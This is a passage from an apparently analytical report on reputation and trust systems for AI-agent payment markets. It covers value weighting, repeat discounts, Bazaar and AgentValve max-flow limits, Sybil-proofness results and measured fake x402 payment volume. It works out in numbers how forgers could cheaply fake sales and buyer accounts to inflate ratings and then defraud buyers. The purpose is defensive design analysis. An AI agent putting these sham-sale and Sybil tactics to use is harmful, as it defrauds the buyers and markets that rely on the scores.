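Taking the logarithm of each payment lets a large sale count for more without dominating the score, but it rewards sellers for splitting sales into small invoices. If a payment of x dollars adds log₁₀(1 + x) to the score, one $1,000 sale adds 3.0. A thousand $1 sales add 0.30 each, or 301 in total, about a hundred times as much. Taking the logarithm of each buyer's total spending with the seller would remove this gain as long as the payments come from one account. It would also discount repeat purchases.

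The logarithm also depends on the unit of money. Of the three sellers with a dollar of sales each, C made one $1 sale, while A and B each made 100 sales at one cent. C's sale counts as much as about 70 one-cent sales if the formula uses dollars, but fewer than seven if it uses cents. A designer would have to choose the unit deliberately, because it determines how steeply the weight rises with the size of a sale.

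Linear weights treat one large sale the same as many small ones with the same total value only if the system adds the weights up. If each weight instead sets what share of the remaining distance to the top score a sale covers, the one large sale raises the score slightly more. For example, if a $1,000 sale covers half the distance, a thousand $1 sales cover 39 per cent of it.

### Why splitting gains nothing under the exponential map

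With Gaur and Sharma's constants, the update size for a purchase at price x is

η = 1 − 1.01^(−0.001x)

After a satisfactory purchase, the remaining distance to the top score, 1 − r, shrinks by the factor 1 − η, which is 1.01^(−0.001x). Two purchases at prices x₁ and x₂ multiply it by

1.01^(−0.001x₁) × 1.01^(−0.001x₂) = 1.01^(−0.001(x₁ + x₂))

The seller's final rating depends only on the total value of its honest sales. A seller with a rating of 0.37 reaches 0.484 with either one honest sale of 20,000 or 200 honest sales of 100. If one buyer makes all 200 purchases, the repeat discount makes them count as about 182, so the seller's rating rises slightly less than it would with a single sale. When each sale covers a share of the remaining distance, only this kind of map makes the result depend on the total alone, because the logarithm of that distance must fall in proportion to the money.

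The same is not true of frauds. An unsatisfactory purchase multiplies the distance by 1 + γη. With the penalty factor γ at 2, one fraud of 20,000 multiplies it by 1.36, while 200 frauds of 100 each multiply it by 1.49. A seller who wants to steal 20,000 is therefore penalized less for doing it all at once, which is what happens in a value imbalance attack.

### What it costs to repair a fraud

To undo the fraud of 20,000, the seller must shrink the distance by a factor of 1.36 again. That takes honest sales with a total value Y such that

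1.01^(0.001Y) = 1.36

Y is about 31,000. Larger frauds are cheaper to repair in relation to their size.

| Price of the fraud | Honest sales needed to repair it | Honest sales per unit stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 31,000 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 82,000 | 0.8 |
| 500,000 | 110,000 | 0.2 |

However large the fraud, honest sales of about 110,000 are enough, since η can't exceed 1.

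Repairing its rating hardly punishes the seller, because it profits from the honest sales needed to do it. At a margin of 25 per cent, the seller makes 7,750 on 31,000 of honest sales. Adding the 20,000 it stole brings the total to 27,750, and its rating is back where it started. An honest seller with the same 51,000 of sales makes 12,750. The dishonest seller makes 15,000 more, which is the cost of the goods it didn't deliver.

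Lost trade has to make up that difference. At a margin of 25 per cent, the seller must permanently lose at least 60,000 of sales because of the fraud. If the seller also has to sell at cost until its rating recovers, it gives up the 7,750, and lost trade still has to add about 7,250, the profit on 29,000 of sales.

Whether customers leave depends on the seller's rating before the fraud. It lowers a rating of 0.50 to 0.32, below the thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 in Gaur and Sharma's examples, so this buyer would turn to other sellers. A seller rated 0.95 drops only to 0.93 and probably loses no trade.

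In Kerr and Cohen's simulation, attackers under the beta system cheated so much that honesty would have been as profitable only if cheating had lost them 37 per cent of their trade. They lost 20 per cent, so cheating was more profitable. Under Trunits, a loss of 20 per cent would have been enough to make honesty as profitable, and the attackers lost 72 per cent because a seller that loses units can't sell as much.

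A designer can make the penalty consistent by multiplying the distance to the top by 1.01^(0.001γx) after a fraud. The rating then becomes

r = 1 − 1.01^(−0.001(H − γF))

where H is the value of all honest sales and F the value of all frauds. A fraud always takes γ times its price to repair, no matter how the seller divides it up. Behind the rating there is now just an account balance, H − γF, which the system should not let fall below zero. The trust-unit balance has the same form. With a reward p of 0.2, a fraud costs as many units as honest sales of five times its price earn, so Trunits has an implied penalty factor of 5.

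The right penalty factor depends on the seller's margin m. If the seller has to give up its profit while it repairs its rating, the loss exceeds the gain from the fraud when

γ > (1 − m)/m

At a margin of 25 per cent, γ has to be above 3, so the factor of 2 in the examples is too low. At a margin of 10 per cent, it has to be above 9. For a web service that spends a tenth of a cent to deliver a one-cent quote, a γ of 0.11 is enough, because the seller saves so little by withholding the quote. The danger with cheap data comes from sellers that have nothing to deliver, and no penalty factor deters them if they can get good ratings from sham sales.

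### A scale made for laptops

Gaur and Sharma's constants suit prices in the thousands, so a one-cent payment barely moves the rating. A new seller would need six million such payments, or $60,000 of honest sales, to reach a rating of 0.45.

The designer could raise λ, the constant 0.001 in the formula, until a one-cent payment covers 5 per cent of the distance. But then a single $1 purchase covers 99.4 per cent, so a seller that has handled $1 gets almost the same rating as one that has handled $100. An exponential map covers between 1 and 99 per cent of the distance only over a price range of about 460 to 1, such as one cent to $4.60.

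Keeping the balance H − γF instead of converting it to a score between 0 and 1 avoids the problem, because the buyer can compare the balance directly with the price of any purchase.

### Asking for more trust when more is at stake

A rating of 0.45 on Gaur and Sharma's scale corresponds to 60,000 of honest sales with no frauds. That is three times the price of a 20,000 purchase, but less than a third of the price of a 200,000 purchase. Sharma and colleagues' 2016 revision makes the required rating rise with the price. By the formula above, a buyer that always wants a record of honest sales worth three times the price should require a rating of 0.06 for a purchase of 2,000, 0.45 for one of 20,000 and 0.95 for one of 100,000. Trunits does something similar automatically, since the number of units a seller must put up is proportional to the price.

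This limits how much a seller can steal in one purchase to a third of its honest trade. Fraud can still be profitable, because the seller keeps the profit on its earlier honest sales. To apply the limit to a public score, the system has to add up sales from different buyers and account for purchases already under way. Otherwise the seller could use the same record to attract ten large orders in one afternoon.

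ReputationPro instead keeps separate records for different kinds of sale. A buyer sees three ratings: one for the exact product, one for a product category within a price range and period, and one for the price range and period alone. The buyer can adjust the category, range and period. A buyer who wants a $1,600 camera might look at how the seller has done with similar cameras between $1,000 and $2,000 in the past three months. The seller with 198 SIM cards and two missing iPhones would have a score of 0 for phones at around $700. Even its first victim would have had a warning, because the seller had no record at that price.

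Separate records need no value weight or penalty factor, and they catch a seller that earns its reputation in one kind of product and cheats in another. Alibaba advised its buyers to check whether a product fits the categories the supplier usually sells. But each record contains less evidence than a combined one would. An honest seller therefore has to build a new record whenever it introduces a more expensive product, and a dishonest one needs fewer fake sales to build a reputation in an empty category.

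Zhang and colleagues tested their system's query speed on four large sets of transactions, each covering 12 months. Their new index cut computing time by 12 to 67 per cent compared with earlier methods, but they did not test whether buyers lose less money. Speed matters much more for a platform with millions of sellers, each offering many products, than for a web service that sells three kinds of data at fixed prices.

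### Value weights in a market with scammers

Researchers at the SingularityNET Foundation, which runs a marketplace for AI services, tested weighting ratings by purchase value in two simulations published in 2019. The simpler one is in *A Reputation System for Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019). The system multiplies each rating by the price of the purchase, adds up the results for each seller, rescales the totals to between 0 and 1, and blends them with the seller's previous scores. It can also weight ratings by the buyers' reputations, but this makes little difference in a market where buyers don't sell.

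The market had up to 1,000 participants trading for up to six months. A fifth of them were scammers, who raised one another's scores with fake purchases and top ratings. Each scammer made ten times as many payments as an honest participant, but the payments were smaller. Honest buyers chose at random among sellers with a score of at least 40 per cent and never returned to a seller that had cheated them. The table shows the share of honest buyers' spending that went to scammers.

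| Average honest payment compared with a scammer's | No score | Equal weights | Value weights | Payments only, no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 20 times as large | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 100 times as large | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Weighting all ratings equally did not reduce losses, because the scammers produced more ratings than anyone else. Weighting ratings by payment value did, by a factor of about ten when honest payments were 100 times as large as fake ones. Logarithmic weights failed in both markets where Kolonin and colleagues tried them, even at a ratio of 100 to 1. They count an honest $100 payment only 6.7 times as much as a fake $1 payment, which is too little when the scammers make ten times as many payments.

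The simulation also showed that a good score reduces the evidence it depends on, because it steers honest buyers away from scammers, leaving fewer buyers with bad experiences to report. Kolonin and colleagues conclude that somebody has to be defrauded before others can avoid the fraud. They also warn that using no score may be safer if there is about as much fake trade as honest trade.

*A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019) supports that warning with a more detailed simulation. The simulated market has product categories, honest sellers of varying quality, and buyers who keep going back to sellers they like. Scammers belong to rings of about eight members who praise one another. Kolonin and colleagues tried nine combinations of a new seller's starting score and the weight given to old scores when new ratings arrive. They call a market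 healthy, semi-healthy or unhealthy depending on how much honest trade exceeds the scammers' trade.

| Market | No score | Best of nine settings | Worst of nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| Semi-healthy | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.14% |
| Unhealthy | 0.06% | 0.07% | 1.32% |

In the unhealthy market, every setting increased losses, and the worst one multiplied them by 22. In the semi-healthy market, no setting reduced them. The score was reliably useful only in the healthy market, where the combination Kolonin and colleagues recommend cut losses from 0.06 to 0.04 per cent.

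Even in the unhealthy market, honest trade was about 37 times as large as the scammers' trade, judging by its figures. That is close to the ratio of 40 in the healthiest market of the simpler simulation, where value weights had cut losses tenfold. The results probably differ because of how buyers chose sellers without a score. In the simpler simulation they chose at random and lost 1.1 per cent of their spending, while in the detailed one they stayed with sellers who had satisfied them and lost only 0.06 per cent. The score could therefore save buyers in the detailed simulation very little, and it could easily send them to a scammer with a fake record.

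How buyers used the score mattered as much as how the system computed it. In a second test, losses without a score were 0.04 per cent. In the unhealthy market, they rose to 0.06 per cent when buyers chose sellers in proportion to their scores, 0.09 per cent when they always chose the top seller, and 1.05 per cent when they picked at random among all sellers above the 40 per cent mark. Even in the semi-healthy market, losses were 0.52 per cent when buyers picked at random above the mark. When buyers choose this way, a scammer only has to reach the mark, and fake ratings are enough for that.

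Updating the score less often reduced losses when half the goods sold in weekly surges. Buyers without a score lost 0.07 per cent. With a score that changed daily, they lost 0.36 per cent in the unhealthy market and 0.35 per cent in the semi-healthy one. With weekly updates, they lost 0.05 and 0.04 per cent, less than without a score. Kolonin and colleagues also found that logarithmic weights made the results worse again.

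The score increased fraud, but in most settings it also raised the average rating that honest buyers gave their purchases, because it helped them find the better honest sellers. In the unhealthy market the gain reached 6 per cent in the first test and 9 per cent in the second, where buyers always chose the top seller. Within a product category with more than three sellers, the scores matched the sellers' true quality closely. A buyer agent that pays one cent per request might accept a slightly higher risk of fraud for better data, but that risk would be a bad trade for an agent that orders laptops.

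Neither simulation includes a value imbalance attack, because the scammers never sell anything honestly to outsiders. The scammers also don't adapt to the value weight, and keep making small payments to one another even though larger ones would raise their scores faster and the money would stay within the ring.

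## When do these rules invite fake buyers and sham sales?

The scammers in the simulations by Kolonin and colleagues never adapted to the scoring rule, and a seller that knows the rule can do better. If the rule discounts repeat purchases, the seller can spread its fake purchases over more accounts. If the rule gives larger deals more weight, the seller can pay itself larger sums. The strength of both rules therefore depends on how much it costs to open another account and to fake another dollar of trade.

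### One forger with many accounts

Let w(n) be the total weight that a public score gives to n purchases by one buyer from one seller. Under a repeat discount, the average weight per purchase, w(n)/n, falls as n grows. A forger who splits the n purchases evenly among k accounts makes only n/k with each, where the average is still higher, so

k · w(n/k) > w(n)

Splitting always increases the total weight under such a rule. It stops doing so only if the average weight never falls, which means the total grows at least linearly and there is no discount.

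A stronger discount on repeat purchases increases the gain from splitting fake purchases among several buyer accounts. The table shows how much 100 fake purchases count under Gaur and Sharma's discount and under the effective-number formula, where ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same buyer.

| Accounts used | Gaur and Sharma | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 2 |
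| 10 | 99.6 | 18 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Extra accounts cost a forger little. A plain wallet needs no registration. Going by the computing fees that Zhang and colleagues measured for their AgentValve protocol, registering an agent on Ethereum costs between 2.5 and 12.5 cents, and an ordinary token transfer costs between 1.3 and 6.7 cents.

Suppose an account costs a = 8 cents and each payment costs c = 2 cents in network fees. An account that makes n purchases costs a + nc and counts as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) separate buyers. The forger gets the most for its money at

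n = √(a(1 − ρ)/(cρ))

purchases per account, which is two if ρ is 0.5. It then needs 75 accounts to look like 100 separate buyers, at a cost of $9.00. Without the discount, it could make all 100 purchases from one account for $2.08. If accounts were free, the forgery would cost $2.00 under either rule. If each account cost $8, the forger would make 20 purchases with each and pay about $441.

Detecting fake accounts has the same effect as making them more expensive. Vu, Papaioannou and Aberer (2010), in *Impact of Trust Management and Information Sharing to Adversarial Cost in Ranking*, analyse a ranking that counts each user only once per item, the strictest possible repeat discount. If the top item has x₁ honest ratings, a bad item has x, honest users err with probability ε and the system catches a fake rating with probability γ, the bad item needs

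(x₁ + x)(1 − 2ε + εγ)/(1 − γ)

fake accounts to reach first place. Suppose the two leading sellers have 100 honest ratings each, the bad seller has 20, and honest buyers err 5 per cent of the time. The bad seller needs 108 accounts if the system catches no fakes, 222 if it catches half and 1,134 if it catches nine in ten. At 10 cents per account and payment, even the last figure comes to only $113.

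### A sham sale costs only the fee

In a sham sale on x402, a forger loses only the network fee, which doesn't depend on the amount. Faking a $1,000 sale therefore costs the same as faking a one-cent sale, but it would cost $29.30 by card.

A seller without $1,000 can fake $1,000 in sales by sending $10 back and forth between its accounts a hundred times. Under Gaur and Sharma's formula, a rating of 0.95 takes satisfactory sales worth about 301,000. If a public score used that formula, a seller could earn that rating for two cents with one sham sale of that size. A 3 per cent fee would raise the cost to about 9,000.

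A score can combine the two rules by adding up each buyer's spending and giving less weight to that buyer's later spending. A forger then has to spread the money over many accounts. In the table, each payment costs 2 cents in network fees, on top of any percentage fee.

| Cost per account | Percentage fee | One sham sale of $1,000 | 100 accounts paying $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | $0.02 | $2 |
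| 8 cents | none | $0.10 | $10 |
| 8 cents | 3% | $30.10 | $40 |
| $5 | none | $5.02 | $502 |
| $5 | 3% | $35.02 | $532 |

These costs deter a forger only if they exceed what it can steal with the fake record. Suppose buyers follow the rule from the previous section and never risk more than a third of a seller's past trade. Then $1,000 of fake trade can attract a $333 order, and only accounts that cost $5 each make the forgery unprofitable. But every honest buyer would also have to pay the $5, which is 500 times the typical x402 payment.

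### How large a fee stops ballot stuffing?

Bhattacharjee and Goel (2005), in *Avoiding ballot stuffing in eBay-like reputation systems*, use a simplified model to derive how the transaction cost must relate to the reputation premium, the extra income a seller earns because of a better score, for fake sales to be unprofitable. They conclude that a reputation system needs transaction costs to work well, and they report experiments on eBay that support this. *On bidder zones, cell phones and ballot stuffing* points out in its account of this result that the seller has to bear the cost.

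For a seller of cheap data, the premium easily exceeds any fee it could afford. If a seller expects 10,000 more sales at one cent each and spends a tenth of a cent on each quote, a sham sale that increases its trade by 1 per cent earns it 90 cents. A flat fee would have to be at least 90 cents to deter the sham sale, and no honest seller could pay that on a one-cent quote.

A percentage fee avoids this problem, but the fee needed to deter sham sales may be more than honest sellers can afford. If buyers will risk a share s of a seller's recorded trade, each dollar of sham sales lets the seller steal s dollars, so the fee has to exceed s. It also has to stay below the honest seller's profit margin. If s is one third and the margin is 25 per cent, no fee meets both conditions. With a 3 per cent fee, buyers would have to keep their combined open orders below 3 per cent of the seller's record,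 so a seller would need more than $33,000 of past trade to attract a single $1,000 order.

A new seller's first few sham sales are the hardest to prevent. Under the beta formula, the first good reports raise the seller's score the most, so a fee that deters the tenth sham sale may not deter the first.

Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, doubted that a fee high enough to deter fakes would be low enough to keep honest users. eBay charged fees, and people still sold fake praise there. Post, Shah and Mislove (2011), in *Bazaar*, found 350 eBay auctions selling positive feedback for 1 to 99 cents. They also describe one eBay user who opened 260 accounts, faked praise between them and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people.

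### No score that everyone shares is safe

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) asked which scores are safe when fake accounts and fake praise are free to create. They represent a market as a graph in which each account is a point and each link shows how much one account trusts another. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of the links, so renaming the accounts would not change it. They proved that no symmetric score is Sybil-proof, meaning safe from this kind of fakery.

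This result holds because a forger can create a fake twin for every account in the market and link the twins in the same way as the originals. The best seller's twin then has the same position as the best seller, so a symmetric score has to rate them equally. Most of the public scores discussed so far are symmetric, including the number of payments, the number of different payers, total money received and the beta formula.

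According to Loiseau's university lecture *Network Economics* (2016), which covers these theorems, one extra account can be enough to improve a seller's place in a symmetric ranking. The proof assumes that links between fake accounts are free, so it doesn't contradict Bhattacharjee and Goel. At 3 per cent, the fees for copying a market with a million dollars of trade would be $30,000.

EigenTrust is vulnerable to fake accounts despite its list of trusted participants. Traupman classes it as symmetric because the list is the same for everyone who asks. An EigenTrust score is the share of time that an imaginary walker spends at an account while following links at random and sometimes restarting from the trusted list. An attacker can trap the walker by linking its main account to fake accounts that link only back to it. The walker then spends about half its time at the main account until the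 next restart. In Traupman's simulations, one fake account raised an attacker's score, and 50 fake accounts more than doubled it.

A safe score therefore has to depend on who is asking. One such score is the maximum flow, which treats each link as a pipe with limited capacity and measures how much could flow from the asking buyer to a seller through all the pipes at once. This equals the capacity of the minimum cut, the narrowest set of pipes that separates the two. A forger can add any number of accounts and links on its own side of the cut without increasing the flow to itself.

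Loiseau distinguishes a seller's value from its rank. Maximum flow prevents Sybils from raising a seller's value, but a seller can still improve its rank by lowering a rival's value. Suppose a buyer trusts seller V for $5 and seller W for $2, and V trusts W for $5. The buyer's maximum flow is $7 to W and $5 to V, so W ranks first. If V withdraws its trust in W, W's flow drops to $2 and V ranks first. PathRank, which ranks sellers by the shortest chain of trust from the buyer, prevents both kinds of manipulation. A seller can harm only rivals whose shortest chain runs through it, and those already rank below it.

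### Maximum flow in Bazaar

Bazaar, which Post and colleagues designed for marketplaces like eBay, uses past sales to limit each purchase. It links two accounts when they complete a successful sale, and the link's capacity is the total value of their successful sales. Before a purchase, the marketplace operator computes the maximum flow between buyer and seller through these links and flags the purchase if its price exceeds that flow.

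In one example, a buyer wants to pay $10 to a seller it has never used. Two other accounts, P and Q, have traded with both. The links through P have capacities of $10 and $2, so that route can carry $2. The links through Q have capacities of $15 and $10, so that route can carry $10. The maximum flow is $12, which covers the $10 payment, so the purchase can go ahead.

Bazaar then puts $10 of capacity on hold, $2 along the route through P and $8 along the route through Q, until the buyer reports how the purchase went. If the buyer is satisfied, Bazaar releases the hold and adds a direct link worth $10. If the buyer complains, Bazaar permanently removes the held capacity.

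| | Before | While on hold | After praise | After a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links through P | $10 and $2 | $8 and $0 | $10 and $2 | $8 and $0 |
| Links through Q | $15 and $10 | $7 and $2 | $15 and $10 | $7 and $2 |
| Direct link | none | none | $10 | none |
| Maximum flow | $12 | $2 | $22 | $2 |

Like the escrow in Trunits, the hold protects buyers while reports are pending. If the buyer gives a neutral report or none, Bazaar releases the hold without adding a link.

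Creating fake accounts doesn't let a cheat steal more. In a second example, a cheat has made one real sale, worth $5, and has faked sales worth hundreds of dollars between five of its own accounts. Any flow from other users to those accounts has to pass through the $5 link. The cheat can steal only $5 in total, because each fraud uses up some of that link's value. More generally, a group of cheats can never steal more than the value of its successful trade with honest users.

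Bazaar adds up money linearly and has no explicit discount for repeat purchases, but one arises anyway. Suppose Sellers A, B and C each have a dollar of sales, and a newcomer has a separate route worth 5 cents to each of their customers. Sellers A and C each made all their sales to a single customer, so only 5 cents can reach each of them. Seller B has 100 customers, and one cent can reach it through each, for a total of a dollar. A single customer's evidence is therefore limited by how much the newcomer trusts that customer, and more purchases or larger payments can't raise the limit.

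### The price of Bazaar's guarantee

Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of feedback from five categories of eBay's British site, covering 8.9 million ratings and 3.2 million users. They built the links from 80 per cent of the ratings and used the rest to simulate purchases. Bazaar wrongly flagged from 1.1 per cent of honest sales in clothes to 4.7 per cent in electronics. These rates include only users with at least five transactions, as many users with fewer had no flow to anyone.

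Bazaar would have flagged an estimated £165,000 of auctions that ended in a complaint, 36 per cent of all such auctions. The estimate uses the excess of each seller's complaints over its praise, by value, without running the flow computation.

If the error rates applied to all sales in the five categories, Bazaar would have flagged about £3 million of honest trade, some 18 times the value of the trade that ended in complaints. The comparison leaves out the frauds that Bazaar would deter, but it suggests that an operator shouldn't simply block flagged purchases. Post and colleagues also suggest requiring escrow or insurance for them.

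Computing the flow took between 1.2 and 6.3 seconds on average, depending on the category. That delay is hardly noticeable on eBay but is long for an agent that buys data several times a minute. The agent could avoid most of the wait by computing its flows to likely sellers in advance.

Bazaar's guarantee limits how much a seller can steal, but it doesn't make honesty more profitable than fraud. An honest sale of $10 adds $10 of capacity and a fraud of $10 removes $10, so the penalty factor, the capacity removed per dollar stolen, is 1. Deterring a seller with a 25 per cent margin takes a factor above 3. An operator could remove $3 or $4 of capacity for every dollar stolen, but it would then have to hold that much capacity during each purchase and would flag more honest sales.

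Bazaar also gives a cheated buyer a reason to keep quiet. Post and colleagues argue that nobody gains from a false complaint, because it destroys capacity on the buyer's own links, but a justified complaint destroys that capacity too. In the example above, the buyer's links to P and Q shrink by $10 in total if it complains and are restored in full if it stays silent. An owner could program its buyer agent to always report failures, but the owner would lose link capacity while other buyers got most of the benefit.

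Bazaar's links also have no direction, so a cheat gains capacity by buying as well as by selling. A cheat that buys $50 of goods it needs anyway from honest sellers loses nothing on the purchases and can then steal $50.

### AgentValve

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, adapts Bazaar to open agent markets. It has no marketplace operator, so a blockchain contract checks the flow, transfers the payment and holds the capacity in a single step. Off-chain programs search for routes, and the contract rejects any route without enough capacity.

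Links in AgentValve run one way, from a satisfied buyer to the seller. This closes the gap in Bazaar, because an honest seller doesn't extend trust to a cheat by receiving money from it. In the simplest example, two links of 10 each lead from honest agents to a cheat with four fake accounts. The cheat can raise the capacities among its own accounts to 1,000, but honest agents still can't have more than 20 at risk at any one time.

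Zhang and colleagues compared AgentValve with two public scores, one that counts positive reports and one that adds up their value. With one fake account, exposure was the same under all three. With 10,000 fake accounts, exposure was 10,000 times as high under the two public scores but did not change under AgentValve. This result follows directly from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

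Because links run one way, a route can pass only through agents that have both received money and spent it. An agent that only buys has no incoming links, so its satisfied purchases don't help anyone else find a seller. If the customers of Sellers A, B and C sell nothing, all three sellers start from zero with every newcomer, even though B has a hundred satisfied customers.

This probably helps explain why AgentValve performed poorly on real data. Zhang and colleagues built a trust graph with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum payments made between January and August 2026. Of 100 test payments, 44 were impossible on any route because the links had too little capacity. AgentValve allowed 50 payments when routes could have up to ten links, and 13 when each payment had to use a single path of at most two links. On an artificial graph with six links per agent, where the longer routes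 were available, it allowed all the payments.

Longer routes let more payments through but also let malicious buyers do more damage. A malicious buyer can pay an honest seller through a chain of honest agents and then complain, which destroys capacity along the whole chain. If a route can have up to H links, the buyer can destroy up to H − 1 dollars of honest capacity for each dollar it has paid to honest agents, or $9 per dollar with ten links. On the Ethereum graph the damage was smaller, averaging 3.6 times the payment with routes of up to eight links. A malicious buyer can also tie up capacity without complaining, by repeatedly leaving payments unresolved until the deadline.

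Allowing a payment over a single link costs between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, so AgentValve is too expensive for one-cent quotes. It makes more sense for purchases of tens of dollars, such as commissioned work. Many of those purchases would probably need only one link, since 87 per cent of the transfers in the data went to someone the payer had paid before.

Zhang and colleagues stress that the limit caps the money at risk at any one moment, not total losses over time. As in Bazaar, honest sales increase a cheat's capacity. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the held capacity becomes available again and the cheat can repeat the fraud.

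### What newcomers pay

A seller with no history has a flow of zero from everyone. Bazaar lets friends vouch for newcomers by lending them some of their own links, which the friends lose if the newcomer cheats. A newcomer without friends can deposit money with the operator, receive links of the same total value, and get the deposit back later unless it has defrauded someone. AgentValve has no operator to judge such cases, so a new seller pays a nonrefundable fee and receives an equal amount of capacity from one of a few trusted accounts. A cheat therefore can't use this starting capacity to steal more than the fee.

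Honest newcomers pay the fee too. A seller with a 25 per cent margin needs $40 of sales to recover a $10 fee. A data seller with a 90 per cent margin needs only about $11, but at one cent per quote that is still about 1,100 sales.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that a market where people can change their names freely has to impose some burden on newcomers. In their model, many players meet in random pairs each round and see each other's full history. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. Each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

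If names are permanent, cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round is enough to keep everyone else cooperating. A cheat can escape this punishment when names are free by returning as a newcomer. If all players stopped cooperating whenever anyone cheated, cooperation would collapse in a large market, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

Treating newcomers worse at first stops players from cheating and then changing names, because it makes starting again unattractive. An established player sometimes cheats a newcomer, who cooperates anyway and can expect better treatment from the next round on. In a large market where players stay for ten rounds on average, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings for this to work.

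The dues cost society a share

α/(2 − α)

of what full cooperation would earn, about 5 per cent if players stay for ten rounds on average and 11 per cent if they stay for five. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better when the market is large and mistakes are rare. They add that letting newcomers start with small stakes is less efficient than having them transfer something to established players. New sellers on eBay pay such dues by accepting lower prices, and a new data seller could offer its first few hundred quotes at a discount. Under a value weight, by contrast, newcomers build their scores slowly through small sales, and nobody gains from the trade they miss.

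An entry fee can replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick show that no single fee suits everyone when some players are richer than others. A fee high enough to deter rich cheats shuts out poor honest players, and the best compromise often shuts some of them out while still failing to deter the richest cheats. The $5 account that made forgery unprofitable earlier has the same weakness. Five dollars is negligible for an agent that makes thousands of purchases, but it would deter someone who wants a single weather forecast. A refundable deposit is easier on honest users, but it deters forgers only if somebody can detect them and keep their deposits.

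Identity checks are the other option. Amazon required its marketplace sellers to provide bank details, pay $40 a month and get approval before listing goods with a high risk of fraud, according to Post and colleagues. The researchers object that such requirements severely restrict who can sell. A seller charging one cent per quote would need 4,000 sales a month to cover the fee.

Friedman and Resnick propose a less intrusive check, a name that each person can obtain only once per market. An intermediary verifies who the person is and signs the new name without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter. A cheat could still trade under other names, but nobody would trust a seller without a once-only name. In their model, these names restore full cooperation without shutting out poorer players. For buyer agents,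 the name would have to belong to the owner, because one person can run thousands of agents. The owner would still have to prove their identity to the intermediary once, and if they started using the name straight away, the intermediary could guess whose it was.

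## What do records of real agent payments show?

Every x402 payment leaves a public record. Researchers have used these records to study how sellers fake trades and whether a score built on real payments can resist the fakes.

### How much of the trade is real?

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on the Base network between September 2025 and June 2026. The usual signs of a fake customer were little use because honest agents also buy around the clock at identical tiny prices, and platforms that run wallets for their customers' agents often fund them all from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore traced whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's own group. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual funder or had addresses too similar to be a coincidence, and sorted the payments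 into three kinds.

| Kind of payment | Share of payments | Share of money | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21% | 54% | $0.82 |
| Internal | 64% | 17% | $0.09 |
| Unattributed | 15% | 29% | $0.63 |

In a fictitious payment, the payer and the seller are the same wallet or belong to a group that no money leaves. An internal payment also stays within a linked group, but some of the group's money reaches outsiders. Ling and colleagues count only fictitious payments as manufactured, because a platform's internal payments might have real customers behind them.

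Unattributed payments went to sellers with no visible link to the payer, but the two may still have been connected. Only $187,861 of this money is known to have reached a seller listed in Coinbase's directory. Genuine trade was therefore worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million, and the payment record isn't enough to narrow that range.

Other estimates, using different methods and periods, also discard much of the recorded volume. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge 2026), written for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, started with $52.7 million of x402 payments on three networks since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Hodge estimates that AI agents, as opposed to ordinary scripts, made between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of that. Both percentages exclude payers that always pay the same price, so they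 would miss an agent that buys the same one-cent quote every morning.

Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that the analytics firm Artemis marked an average of 64 per cent of x402 payments as gamed between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90 per cent on the worst day. Artemis keeps its filter's rules secret so that forgers can't work around them. For one 30-day period, Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives totals of $24 million from a press report, $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after Artemis's filter. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of $15 million since May 2025. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that a later analysis by Visa and Artemis raised that total to $19 million and found that about 4,000 wallets did 90 per cent of the spending.

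### Most fake trade is repetition

The largest fakes that Ling and colleagues found used few wallets to make millions of payments. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27.1 million times and stopped within the same two seconds. In another group, one funder supplied 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to the group's own seller. The seller sent 98 per cent of its takings back to the funder. In a third group, four wallets made 8.9 million payments. Together, these 344 wallets made about half of the payments in the study.

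A repeat discount would have removed nearly all of these payments. A score that counted each buyer once would count 344 buyers instead of 67.5 million payments, and three of those buyers are sellers paying themselves. The operators had little reason to use more wallets, since public rankings such as x402scan order services by their number of payments. A ranking by number of buyers would give them a reason to add wallets, and new wallets are cheap. The discount would work well against the fakes on record, but probably less well once forgers had adapted to it.

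Weighting each payment by its amount would have raised fictitious payments' share of the evidence from 21 to 54 per cent, because they were larger on average than the others.

Sham sales are also cheaper than the 1.7 cents per payment assumed so far. Facilitators, the companies that process x402 payments, pay the network fee for the payer. Ling and colleagues estimate the fees for all 136.7 million payments at about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each. The operator with 337 wallets lost $6,917, or about a fiftieth of a cent per payment.

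Charging for payments seems to reduce fake payments, as Bhattacharjee and Goel's model predicts. The largest facilitator introduced a fee per payment on 1 January 2026, and daily payments began their steepest lasting fall that day. However, some operators were shutting down their wallets in the same weeks, and Ling and colleagues don't separate the two causes.

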